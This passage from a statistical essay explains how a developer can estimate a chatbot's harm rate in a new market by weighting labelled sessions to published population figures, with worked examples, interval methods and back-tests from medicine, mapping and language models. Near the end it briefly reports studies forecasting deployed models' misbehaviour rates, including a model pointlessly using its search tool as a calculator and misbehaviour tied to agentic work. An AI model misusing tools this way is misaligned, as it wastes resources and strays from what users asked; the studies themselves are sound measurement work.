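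Amoukou and colleagues therefore divide each covariate, and also the model's predictions, into ten bins with roughly equal numbers of records, then match the share in every bin. In their experiments, this estimated target error more accurately than rival weighting methods. Ten covariates plus the predictions give 11 sets of ten bins. The shares in each set sum to one, so matching nine of them fixes the tenth, and the analyst has 99 figures to match.

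Binning a covariate approximates a curve with a step function, which is linear in the bin indicators, so the remaining error depends on how much the harm rate varies within each bin. Narrower bins reduce this error but contain fewer records. Binning covariates one at a time doesn't help with interactions, because it doesn't fix the covariates' joint distribution. To handle interactions, Amoukou and colleagues suggest binning pairs of covariates together, or training a decision tree to distinguish source records from target records and using its leaves as the groups. Training that tree requires individual target records. A developer without them could instead train a tree to predict the harm labels in the source sample, then ask a local partner what share of its customers falls in each leaf. In the example, if the tree isolated the sessions with both attributes, the developer would ask for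 the missing figure, the share with both.

Model scores capture interactions more compactly, because a score can depend on any number of covariates in any combination. Suppose a score sorts sessions into bins, and the harm rate within each bin is the same in both populations. The target harm rate is then the sum, over the bins, of each bin's target share times its harm rate, and weights that reproduce the target shares give exactly that rate. If a harm score for the example takes the four values 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%, sessions with both attributes have their own bin, so the published bin shares would include the share of sessions with both.

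Population tables don't contain such scores, but a local partner could return the share of its records in each bin, or just the average score. (Amoukou and colleagues work with tables of meaningful features, where the model's own prediction is a natural score. For a chatbot, the developer would need a separate model that predicts harm.)

Matching the average harm score can give the right harm rate even when the score is wrong, whereas taking the average as the harm rate would not. Suppose the score is half the true harm rate in every cell, so the partner's average is 2.0% when the true rate is 4.0%. If the developer matches that average, the weighted harm rate is 4.0%, because harm is a linear function of the score.

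A score that leaves out something important gives a less accurate estimate. A score based only on age would split the source sample into over-60s, with a 4.7% harm rate, and everyone else, with 1.6%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 3.1%, but the true rate is 4.0% if 25% of people in the new market are both over 60 and non-native speakers. Over-60s have a higher harm rate in the new market because half of them are non-native speakers, compared with a third in the source sample. Matching the features as well as the score, as Amoukou and colleagues do, gives some protection against this error.

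### Figures split by outcome

El-Hay and Yanover can also match averages published separately for patients with and without the outcome, because the functions they match may depend on the outcome as well as the covariates.

An invented example shows what the split adds. A hospital's model predicts a complication for every smoker and for nobody else. In the source data, 15% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers had the complication. In another hospital's published table, 10% of patients had the complication, and 60% of the patients with it smoked, compared with 20% of those without it.

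The overall share of smokers there is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. If an analyst matches only this figure, the estimated error rate is 0.24 × 85% + 0.76 × 5% = 24.2%. With the split figures, the analyst can add up the two kinds of error. Non-smokers with the complication make up 0.1 × 40% = 4% of patients, and smokers without it make up 0.9 × 20% = 18%, so the error rate is 22%.

The first estimate is off because the covariate shift assumption fails. At the second hospital, 25% of smokers had the complication, compared with 15% in the source. Matching covariates alone can't change the rate among smokers, but matching the split figures can, because the weights can then differ between smokers with and without the complication. With several covariates, the result would no longer be exact, because the split table doesn't show how they combine.

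Figures split by outcome are useful when the outcome exists independently of the model, as a complication does. Before launch, though, a developer has no outcomes from the target market to split by. If the outcome is harm itself, a split table would start with the share of sessions with harm, which is the number the developer wants to estimate.

Amoukou and colleagues describe a method for when the outcome rate is unknown. The analyst tries a grid of possible rates, computes weights for each, and keeps the rate whose weights best reproduce the target's covariates. This can work with full target records, because the outcome may be related to features of the covariates that the matched averages don't capture. The method fails in the constructed example because every cell has both harmful and harmless sessions, so one set of weights matches both 50% shares with a harm rate of 3% and another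 matches them with a rate of 30%. To choose between these rates, an analyst would need further target figures that weren't used in the matching.

### The cost of matching too much

So far every extra figure has looked like a gain. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, worked out what an unnecessary one costs. They reweight randomised trials to estimate a treatment's effect in a new population, using categorical covariates. Suppose the analyst adds a covariate V that differs between the populations but has no bearing on the effect and is independent of the other covariates. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by

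Σ (target share of v)² / (source share of v)

where the sum runs over the categories of V. The factor is 1 if the shares are equal and grows with the difference. Simulated trials of 150 people agreed with the formula.

The same factor applies to a weighted harm rate when the target shares are known, because it is the average square of the weight that V contributes. For an irrelevant attribute whose share goes from 30% to 50%, the factor is 0.25/0.3 + 0.25/0.7 = 1.19. One such attribute is tolerable, but ten independent ones multiply the variance by 5.7, so 1,000 records give about the precision that 175 would have given without them. A single attribute that goes from 10% to 50% multiplies the variance by 2.8.

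Whether a covariate is irrelevant depends on the quantity being estimated. In a simulation with covariates from a brain-injury trial and a French trauma registry, Colnet and colleagues found that adding a coma score made the estimate of the drug's effect noisier. The score affected patients' outcomes but not how much the drug helped them. A developer is estimating an absolute rate, so a covariate that affects outcomes in this way would belong on the list of figures to match.

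Matching covariates that predict the outcome but have the same distribution in both populations reduces the variance, because it removes chance differences between the source sample and its own population. For rare harms the gain is small. In the example, differences between the four cells account for only about 3% of the variance of the harm label, and the rest is chance within cells. Even if the new market had the same mix of cells and we knew that mix exactly, matching it could cut the variance by only about 3%.

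Colnet and colleagues observe that practitioners usually match almost everything available for fear of missing something, and they would rather have experts choose a short list. I think the fear is reasonable, because omitting a necessary figure biases the estimate without any visible sign, while including an unnecessary one widens the interval, which a reviewer can see. That is a reason to include borderline cases, but not covariates that nobody can connect to harm.

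### A rule for ranking the candidates

The attributes worth matching are those that predict the loss and differ between the populations. A rough score for a yes/no attribute is the difference it makes to the harm rate multiplied by the change in its share between the populations. The first two rows below use the slopes from the regression of harm on both attributes. The other two rows are invented additions to the example.

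| Candidate | Difference in harm rate | Source share | Market share | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native speaker | 3.9 points | 30% | 50% | 0.78 points |
| Over 60 | 2.9 points | 30% | 50% | 0.58 points |
| Uses a phone | 0.1 points | 40% | 80% | 0.04 points |
| Weekend session | 2.0 points | 28% | 29% | 0.02 points |

Phone use should be left out, even though its share changes by far the most between the markets. If it is independent of the other attributes, matching it would multiply the variance by 1.67 and move the estimate by only 0.04 points. Weekend use predicts harm quite well but its share hardly changes, so it can be included if the figure is reliable and left out otherwise.

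The table gives no market share for the overlap of age and language because none is available. This share is the first figure to request, because each 10 points of overlap adds 0.6 points to the harm rate, and an overlap of 40% would put the true rate 0.8 points above the raking estimate.

The interaction is estimated at 6 points, but with only 25 harmful sessions its 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 12.7. An analyst who kept only statistically significant terms would therefore drop it and wrongly conclude that the two margins were enough. It is better to rank candidate figures by how large their effect could plausibly be, using evidence from earlier versions of the product or similar markets as well as the current labels, and to fix the list before computing any weighted harm rate. Otherwise the analyst may be tempted to keep adding and removing figures until the estimate falls below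 the limit.

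## Putting an interval around the estimate

The raking estimate of 4.08% is based on 25 harmful sessions. Another sample of 1,000 sessions from the same source population could easily have contained 18 or 32, which would have changed the estimate even with perfect weights. The target figures also add sampling error unless they come from a full count.

### The interval with fixed weights

The simplest calculation treats the weights and the number of sessions in each cell as fixed, so that only the harm labels can vary. A cell with n_c sessions, harm rate r_c and a share s_c of the total weight then adds this much to the variance of the estimate:

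s_c² × r_c × (1 − r_c) / n_c

| Cell | Sessions | Share of weight | Harm rate | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 26.4% | 1% | 2% |
| A only | 200 | 23.6% | 2% | 7% |
| B only | 200 | 23.6% | 3% | 10% |
| Both | 100 | 26.4% | 10% | 81% |

The standard error is 0.88 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 4.08% ± 1.96 × 0.88, or 2.4% to 5.8%. The estimate is below the developer's 5% limit, but the interval includes the limit, so the data are also compatible with a true rate above 5%.

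Four fifths of the variance comes from the 100 sessions with both attributes, so extra labelling is most useful there. Labelling 200 more of these sessions would cut the standard error to about 0.60 points if their harm rate stayed at 10%. (Each of the resulting 300 sessions would need a starting weight of one third.) Labelling 200 more sessions with neither attribute instead would leave the standard error at 0.88 points.

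This calculation assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions from the same user tend to resemble each other. If users have b sessions each and the correlation between two sessions from the same user is c, the variance grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (b − 1) × c. With five sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4 and the interval widens to 2.0%–6.1%.

### Effective sample size

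Analysts often summarise the cost of unequal weights in one number, the effective sample size. The usual formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 500 × 0.528² + 400 × 1.180² + 100 × 2.639², or about 1,393. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,393, or about 718. Ferreira writes the same relation as n divided by a design effect, which is 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights, or 1.39 here. In the market where each attribute covers 80% of sessions, raking gives an effective sample size of only 227.

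Kish's formula uses only the weights, not the outcome. *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for weighting surveys, points out that the formula assumes no correlation between the two. In the example they are strongly related, because the sessions with the largest weights also have the highest harm rate. Treating the sample as 718 equally weighted records would give a standard error of 0.74 points, which is too small. The correct standard error is 0.88 points, equivalent to that from about 500 equally weighted records. Kish's number is useful for comparing sets of weights, but an analyst should not calculate the interval from it.

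### Both sources of error in one formula

Sheng and colleagues derive a large-sample variance for the entropy balancing estimate that includes the error in the target figures. Divided by the number of source records, it is

variance = (1/n) × Var[U] + (1/N) × ωᵀVω

U = π(x) × [y − μ − ω·(Φ(x) − m)]

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of source records, and N is the number of people or sessions behind the published averages.
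- π(x) is the calibration weight, scaled to average 1.
- y is the outcome, μ is the weighted harm rate, and m is the list of target averages.
- ω is the list of slopes from a weighted regression of harm on the matched functions.
- V is the covariance matrix of the matched functions in the target population.

The slopes also measure how much the estimate changes when a target figure changes. In the example they are 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, so if the true share of over-60s were 55% instead of 50%, the estimate would rise by about 0.2 points.

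The first term accounts for sampling error in the source sample. It uses the regression residuals because calibration removes chance differences in the matched functions. In the example, this term again gives 0.88 points.

The second term accounts for sampling error in the target figures. If both 50% shares come from one survey of 200 people, it contributes 0.23 points. The two errors combine as √(0.88² + 0.23²) = 0.91, and the interval becomes 2.3% to 5.9%. The survey adds little here only because the source sample is so small. With 100,000 source sessions, the first term would fall to 0.09 points and the survey would be the main source of sampling error. If the survey was weighted, N should be its effective sample size. If the shares come from two separate surveys, each has its own N, and their covariance is zero because the errors are independent.

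A publication that reports only averages doesn't supply all of V. The variance of a share follows from the share itself, as m(1 − m), but the variance of age requires a published standard deviation, and a covariance requires information on how two characteristics occur together. Sheng and colleagues fill the gaps from the weighted source records. With weights that add up to 1, their estimate is

V̂ = Σ w_i Φ(x_i)Φ(x_i)ᵀ − m mᵀ

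In the example, the estimated covariance is 0.264 − 0.25 = 0.014, where 0.264 is only a raking estimate of the share of the market with both attributes. If the true share were 40%, the covariance would be 0.15 and, with the same slopes, the second term would contribute 0.29 points instead of 0.23.

The approximation is reliable in large samples if the log density ratio is linear in the matched functions. Otherwise it can fail even when the estimate is right. A harm rate that is linear in the matched functions is enough to make the estimate right, but it does not ensure that the weighted records reproduce the target's covariances.

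Many analysts drop the second term and treat the published averages as exact. According to *On matching-adjusted indirect comparison and calibration estimation* (2021), this is roughly valid when the target data source is much larger than the source sample. The approximation is good if the averages come from a census but poor if they come from a small market survey.

The drug-comparison literature can seem to justify leaving more out of the variance than that. In *The Statistical Performance of Matching-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons*, Cheng, Ayyagari and Signorovitch (2019) split the variance into parts for the outcomes, the estimated weights and the estimated target averages. They argue that leaving out the last two parts usually makes the standard error slightly too large, provided the membership model is correct. In the example, leaving out the part for the estimated weights does raise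 the standard error, to 0.90 points.

Their argument about the target averages doesn't carry over to a developer. A drug comparison subtracts the average outcome of the competitor's patients, who are the same people the published covariates describe. If those patients happen to be older than usual, both sides of the subtraction shift in the same direction and much of the error cancels. A developer has no outcomes from the new market to subtract, so nothing cancels, and leaving out the error in the target averages always makes the interval too narrow.

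### Resampling instead of a formula

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated calculation. In the example, the analyst draws 1,000 sessions from the source sample with replacement, computes new weights, records the weighted harm rate, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form the interval. If sessions from the same user are related, the analyst should draw users instead of sessions and include all the sessions of each user drawn.

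It is important to recompute the weights for each bootstrap resample. Remiro-Azócar (2022), in *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, notes that most implementations of the usual variance formula treat the weights as fixed, and that the formula has understated variability when the effective sample size is small. He recommends the bootstrap as a practical alternative. *Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data* gives the same warning about small effective samples but criticizes the bootstrap for taking far more computation. The extra computation matters in a simulation study with thousands of datasets, but a developer with one dataset and a few matched figures can usually manage it.

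An ordinary bootstrap keeps the target figures fixed. In *Confidence Interval Construction for Causally Generalized Estimates With Target Sample Summary Information*, Chen, Chen and Yu (2026) vary them too. In each round, they resample the source records and draw new target averages from a normal distribution centred on the published ones. The distribution uses the published variances or, for shares, variances calculated from the shares and N. It takes the correlations between the averages from the source records. They then weight the resampled records to match the new averages and record the estimate.

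Sheng and colleagues object to the borrowed correlations because these may not hold in the target population once the covariates have shifted. They instead take the correlations from the weighted source records, which is better if the weights are right. In most cases the correlations affect only the smaller part of the variance, so choosing between the two approaches matters less than including the target error at all.

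Chen and colleagues tested the method on estimates of treatment effects. In simulations with 800 records across both populations, their 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time when the conditions for a correct estimate held. They also estimated how much a heart ultrasound improved the survival of medical intensive-care patients, using records from 1,364 surgical intensive-care patients and only means and variances for the medical group. The estimate was 5.3 percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to 10.8. The medical patients' own records gave 6.3 points, with an interval from 4.0 to 8.7. The summary-based interval included both 6.3 and zero, and was more than twice as wide as the interval from the medical patients' records.

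For some resamples, no weights can match the targets. If only three of the 1,000 source sessions had both attributes and each attribute covered 60% of the market, about 5% of resamples would contain none of the three sessions and so have no solution. Discarding such resamples hides the uncertainty caused by poor coverage. In one of Chen and colleagues' smaller simulations, 26% of resamples had no exact solution and the intervals contained the true value only 87.3% of the time. Allowing approximate matches in those resamples raised this to 92.6% and made the intervals 1.8 times as wide on average. An analyst should report how many resamples failed, because a large number is a sign that the whole estimate depends on a few records.

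### What a correct standard error leaves out

An interval can be in the wrong place even when its standard error is accurate. In Sheng and colleagues' missing-interaction scenario, with a continuous outcome and 1,000 records on each side, the formula gave an average standard deviation of 0.075 for the entropy balancing estimates, close to the actual 0.076. But the 95% intervals were centred on the wrong value, so only 65.7% of them contained the true one. Resampling has the same weakness. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, coverage fell to 76% when treatment effects depended on covariates whose target averages were unpublished.

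*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a version of effective sample size that includes bias. It is the size of a simple random sample from the target population that would have the same mean squared error (variance plus squared bias). If the overlap in the new market is 40%, the true harm rate is 4.9% and raking is about 0.8 points too low. The developer's 1,000 sessions then have an effective sample size of about 320. A million source sessions with the same bias would have an effective sample size of only about 700, although Kish's formula would give 718,000. The developer can't compute the bias-adjusted size before launch because it requires the true rate.

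The interval also doesn't account for failures of the covariate shift assumption or errors in the labels. If reviewers miss one harmful session in five, an estimate of 4.08% corresponds to a true rate of 5.1%, and more bootstrap replicates or a better variance formula won't reveal the difference.

### When no harm occurs

Suppose the developer also tracks a rarer and more serious harm, and reviewers found no cases of it in the 1,000 sessions. Every set of weights gives an estimate of 0%. The variance formulas give a standard error of zero, and every bootstrap resample contains no cases, so both methods produce an interval from 0% to 0%.

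When a sample contains no cases of a harm, the rule of three is the standard way to set an upper limit on its rate. If the harm occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n × p = 3. So 3/n is a one-sided 95% upper limit for p. Using the effective sample size for n gives 3/718 = 0.42%, but this is not necessarily a valid 95% limit.

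That limit is too low. Suppose the harm occurs only in sessions with both attributes, and in 3% of those. The chance of finding no harm in the 100 such sessions is about 5%, so the data don't rule this out. These sessions make up 26.4% of the weighted market, so the overall rate would be 0.264 × 3% = 0.79%. Using 718 in the rule of three assumes in effect that the harm is equally common in every cell, which is hard to justify when nobody has yet observed the harm.

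A correct limit follows from the same reasoning. For a result of zero to have a 5% chance, the expected number of harmful sessions in the whole source sample can be at most about three. Each expected harmful session adds its weight divided by n to the target rate, so the worst case puts all three in the cell with the largest weight:

upper limit = 3 × largest weight / n = 3 × 2.64 / 1,000 = 0.79%

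In the market with 80% shares, where the largest weight is 6.46, the limit is 1.9%. Extra labelling is again most useful in the cell with both attributes. If reviewers checked 200 more of those sessions and found no harm, the limit would fall from 0.79% to 0.35%, and the cells with one attribute would then determine it.

Health statisticians face the same problem with age-adjusted death rates, which weight each age group's rate by the group's share of a standard population. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, note that nobody knows an exact interval for such a weighted sum, and they compare four approximations. The most cautious, the Fay–Feuer interval, uses a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution for positive numbers) with the same mean and variance as the weighted rate. For the upper limit, it first adds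 one imaginary event to the cell with the largest weight. When no events are observed, this gives exactly the limit of three times the largest weight divided by n.

For the 25 harmful sessions in the original example, the Fay–Feuer interval runs from 2.5% to 6.4%, compared with 2.4% to 5.8% from the normal approximation. Only the upper end matters for a 5% limit, and the normal approximation probably puts it too close to that limit.

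Talih and colleagues tested the four intervals on simulated deaths based on US county records. When the weights varied widely, some of the narrower intervals often failed. For deaths from congenital malformations in some smaller population groups, one of these reached 95% coverage in only about three quarters of the counties with 10 to 99 deaths and widely varying weights. The Fay–Feuer interval reached it in all of them. Simulations support the Fay–Feuer interval's reliability, but it is still a conjecture. The interval also treats the target shares as known, so an analyst who takes them from a survey has to allow for their error separately.

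Exact limits for individual cells are easier to calculate because they involve no weighting. For the cell with both attributes, 10 harmful sessions in 100 give an exact 95% interval of 4.9% to 17.6%. This interval is worth reporting separately, because a harm rate that is tolerable on average may not be tolerable for older non-native speakers. But adding up the cells' upper limits, even with weights, gives too high a limit for the overall rate. With no harm observed, the four limits are 0.6%, 1.5%, 1.5% and 3%, and their weighted sum is 1.7%. That sum assumes all four cells are at their limits at once, in which case the chance of observing no harm would be about six in a million.

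### Borrowing strength for small groups

A developer with dozens of groups will have some with only ten or twenty labelled sessions, whose observed harm rates are mostly noise. Partial pooling moves each group's observed rate towards the prediction of a model fitted to all the groups. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use it to estimate language models' accuracy by topic. Their estimate for a group is

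B × (model's prediction) + (1 − B) × (observed rate), with B = σ² / (σ² + A)

where σ² is the sampling variance of the observed rate and A measures how much true group rates differ from the predictions. Small groups have a large σ², so their estimates stay close to the prediction, while large groups mostly keep their own rates. The analyst estimates A by averaging the squared gaps between observed and predicted rates and subtracting the part that sampling noise explains.

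Across the question-answering datasets, the average squared error was about 30% lower than with the observed rates and 20% lower than with the model's predictions alone. The intervals were about 20% narrower than those for the observed rates. Most contained the true value at least 90% of the time, though the wider intervals consistently reached 95%.

In the constructed example, pooling would work against the developer's interests. The regression of harm on A and B, without an interaction, predicts a 7.3% harm rate for sessions with both attributes, but the observed rate is 10%. If true cell rates typically differ from the predictions by 2 points, pooling gives 8.1%. Pooling all four cells lowers the market estimate from 4.08% to 3.7%. Most of the fall comes from assuming that the interaction is probably smaller than it looks. That may be right, since 10 harmful sessions are weak evidence,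 but it makes the model look safer where the developer knows least. Four cells are also far too few to estimate how much true rates vary around the predictions. Fogliato and colleagues had at least 40 groups in each dataset.

When a small group has no observed harm, calculating σ² from the observed rate gives zero. B is then zero too, so the group keeps its 0% rate without any pooling. Calculating σ² from the predicted rate avoids this.

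Mixed models pool the data and produce the interval in one step, by treating differences between groups or questions as draws from a common distribution. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, applied them to 22 language models and three benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages and the intervals were narrower, but mixed models require more assumptions about the data. The analysis also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A developer can reduce the second kind at little expense by running the model several times on each stored prompt and labelling every output, but reducing variation between prompts requires more sessions.

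## Testing the method where the true rate is known

To check whether the weighted estimate is centred on the right value, an analyst needs a population whose true rate has been measured. In a back-test, the analyst treats that population as the new market, computes weights from its summary figures alone, and compares the weighted estimate with the true rate. The comparison also includes the unweighted source rate, because weighting is useful only if it gives an estimate closer to the true rate.

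### Medical risk models

Many of the published back-tests come from medicine and measure a model's AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how often something goes wrong, so these tests are only indirect evidence about harm rates.

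El-Hay and Yanover began with simulated patients. Each had ten features, two of which directly affected a yes/no outcome. In the target population, one of those two had a fifth of its original effect. The method received the mean and variance of every feature, separately for patients with and without the outcome, but no correlations between features. The results are averages over 200 simulations, with 5,000 records in each dataset.

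| Unreported change in correlations | Source AUC | Target AUC | Average error of the estimate | Relative entropy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.841 | 0.726 | 0.011 | 0.41 |
| Medium | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.019 | 1.37 |
| Strong | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.043 | 4.04 |

Weighting removed about 90% of the gap between source and target when the changes were weak, and about 60% when they were strong. The last column measures how far the weights are from uniform, which an analyst can compute without knowing any target outcomes. A value of 0.41 corresponds to spreading all the weight evenly over about 3,300 of the 5,000 records, and 4.04 to spreading it over only 88. A very large value is therefore a warning that the estimate may be unreliable.

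A developer should expect worse results than these. One feature's effect on the outcome changed, so the covariate shift assumption was false. The weights could correct for this only because the target figures were split by outcome, which isn't possible before launch.

El-Hay and Yanover then used real records of patients with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. They trained models to predict surgery or death within three years, using patients over 34 as the source and younger ones as the target. A second test used patients up to 64 as the source and older ones as the target. Complications occurred in 30.8% of patients over 64, compared with 8.1% of the rest. The researchers left age out of the features to imitate a hidden difference between populations. The estimates were still close to the actual AUC, most noticeably for the youngest patients, where source and target AUC were furthest apart.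 Estimates for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland from English records were also much better than the English AUC alone.

Their test on stroke risk scores is closer to a developer's situation, because they had no access to the target records. They weighted British patients to match published shares for age bands, smoking history and conditions such as diabetes, then compared the estimated AUCs with those another team reported. For a score called ATRIA, the 95% interval contained the reported AUC in three of six databases. In two of the others, the estimate was closer to the reported AUC than the British AUC was.

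Three of the six 95% intervals missed the true rate. If the intervals were independent and correctly calculated, three or more would miss only about 0.2% of the time. They weren't independent, because they shared one source sample, but the most likely explanation for the misses is that the intervals accounted for little besides sampling error.

El-Hay and colleagues had patient records for both source and target in their 2023 benchmark (a fuller version followed in 2025). They trained models on each of five US databases to predict five outcomes, such as fractures and seizures, and estimated how each model would perform on the other four. This gave 100 combinations for each of two types of model, one that used only age and sex and one that added 84 items of medical history.

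For most of the larger models, the weighted AUC was closer to the true AUC than the source AUC was. With age and sex alone, weighting sometimes made the estimate worse. In some of these cases, the software had returned no estimate for the larger model, which suggests that the two databases had too little overlap in medical history. The age and sex figures matched without any such warning. So matching only a few figures can hide a coverage problem as well as fail to correct it.

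The benchmark's most accurate results were for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0). Like a harm rate, a Brier score is an average loss, but here it depended heavily on the outcome rate because the outcomes were rare. In the database of employees and their families, 0.38% of patients had a seizure, and a model that gave everyone that same risk would have a Brier score of about 0.0038. The method used figures split by outcome, and if these also determined the outcome rate, they nearly determined the Brier score. A developer has no equivalent figure for harm, so the method may not estimate harm rates as accurately.

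### Hundreds of shifts in tabular data

Amoukou and colleagues tested estimates of a model's error, defined as the average gap between its predicted probability and the true label. They used three datasets, on incomes, home-equity loans and health, and split each in two by one feature at a time, for example into people above and below the median age. The source was one part plus a random 10% of the other, and the target was the remaining 90% of that other part, which gave 292 shifts. In a second set of tests, they also changed the share of positive labels, to 20% in the source and 50% in the target. In a third set, models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, using US census data from different states and years.

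Their method is entropy balancing on the binned shares that their alignment theorem suggests. The table compares it with a membership model, with SEES-C (which learns the density ratio directly) and with kernel mean matching, which they set up to match only each feature's average. All figures are in percentage points, and the last four columns give the average absolute error of the estimates.

| Change in true error from source to target | Entropy balancing | SEES-C | Membership model | Kernel mean matching |
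|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature: −14.9 to −7.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| One feature: −7.5 to 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| One feature: 0 to 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 15.8 |
| One feature: 10.6 to 21.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 11.1 |
| Features and labels: 8.2 to 14.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 12.8 | 17.2 |
| Features and labels: 14.6 to 20.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Features and labels: 20.9 to 27.2 | 3.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 22.7 |
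| Features and labels: 27.2 to 33.6 | 6.4 | 22.2 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| Census: 24 to 33.8 | 5.5 | 18.6 | 16.7 | Not run |

When one feature defined the shift, entropy balancing missed the true error rate by about one point on average, even where that rate rose by more than ten points. It beat the membership model in every row, although the membership model used complete target records. Kernel mean matching, which matched only averages, did badly whenever the error rose. It also computes its weights differently, so matching only averages may not explain all of its failure.

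The census tests are the most like entering a new market, because they use real differences between states and years. The estimates in that row missed by 5.5 points on average, which is more than the developer's 5% limit. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since errors in predicting income are far more common than harmful sessions, but a method that removes four fifths of a large gap can still leave a large error.

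Amoukou and colleagues also checked whether each method could detect harmful shifts, meaning those where the error was higher in the target than in the source. For the single-feature shifts, entropy balancing detected 76.5% of the harmful ones and raised false alarms for 5.6% of the others. If half of all new markets were worse than the source, about one in five of the markets that such a test did not flag would be worse. For the census shifts, it detected 97.8%, but false alarms were impossible because the error rose in every shift.

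The tests gave the method advantages that a developer working from a census table in a real launch wouldn't have. The researchers added 10% of the other group to the source, which guaranteed some coverage of the target. They also computed the target figures from the target records, so the figures had no rounding, described the right people and included the shares of the model's own predictions.

### Simulated maps and drug trials

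Geographers have a similar problem when they judge how accurate a map is, because measuring stations are rarely spread evenly over a country. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, rake a model's test errors to match the region as a whole. They simulated regions where they knew the true error at 10,000 points and gave the model only 200 measurements. When the measurements were clustered, or were concentrated at one end of the region, ordinary cross-validation made the model look too accurate. (Cross-validation repeatedly tests a model on records left out of its training.)

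Raking removed nearly all of this bias when the weights matched both the main environmental variable and the distance to the nearest measurement. Matching distance alone was enough only for the clustered measurements. Distance matters because values far from any measurement are harder to predict. For a chatbot, task length may matter in a similar way.

Brenning and Suesse also estimated the error of a German nitrogen dioxide map, where half of the 503 stations are in the most populous 2% of areas. Weighting lowered the estimated error by 15–35%, with an effective sample size of just 63. The reduction is plausible because pollution varies less in the countryside, but nobody has measured the true error across the country, so this result is not a back-test of the method.

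Weighting cannot correct for some differences between places, whichever figures it uses. *Post-Progression Treatment Regimes and the Limits of Cross-Trial Survival Transport* (2026) proves this for trials in which doctors follow different treatment policies. Suppose two target populations have identical covariates but different policies, so that a drug's true effect differs between them. Both populations get the same weights and therefore the same estimate, which can be right for at most one of them. A developer can learn how large such differences tend to be only by comparing real markets.

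### Language models

No one appears to have published a back-test of calibration weights on a language model. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives a way to weight benchmark scores to match the mix of questions expected in use, but its experiments only estimate accuracy within groups of questions.

The Google study *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) weighted the examples in an offline test of text correction on phones so that a model's score would predict live results, such as how often users accepted its corrections. The researchers learned the weights from ten deployed models. When they left out one model at a time, the weights reduced the squared prediction error by about a quarter compared with equal weights. The reduction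 was about 40% on five further models. The improvement is uncertain because the errors varied so much between models. The weights also came from live results rather than population figures.

OpenAI has compared predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour, but did not weight the predictions to population figures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the new model's rate after release. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

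For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same in only 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the forecasts were more accurate in 8 of those. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model pointlessly uses its search tool as a calculator. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

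Williams and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from changes in what users asked. If they had perfectly reproduced the conditions of real use, including the model's tools, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The mix of conversations, which weighting can correct, therefore mattered less than the quality of the simulation. But this result comes from two versions of one product, and the mix probably differs more between countries. A developer who reruns stored prompts through a newer model will probably have the same trouble reproducing its tools.

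In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced OpenAI's private records with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for three recent models were off by a factor of about three on average. If an estimate of 4.08% were off by up to a factor of three, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 12%. Errors were about 37 times larger for the types of misbehaviour most closely tied to agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI could turn this into a real back-test by weighting the WildChat conversations to match the topic shares it publishes, then checking whether the errors shrink.

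### What average accuracy says about one new market

A method that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in the next market. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (2024) reports a similar problem with a model for patients who had bleeding around the brain. The researchers tested the model on each of 14 studies after fitting it to the other 13. The mean AUC was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.78, but the AUC for single studies ranged from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.84. Most of this variation came from real differences between the studies.

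Similar patients didn't guarantee similar results. Patients in the Leeds study were among the hardest to tell apart from the rest, yet the AUC there was only 0.66. The interval was wide (0.52 to 0.79), so chance may be part of the reason. Still, weighting by patient characteristics would probably have changed the AUC little, because the patients were already similar.

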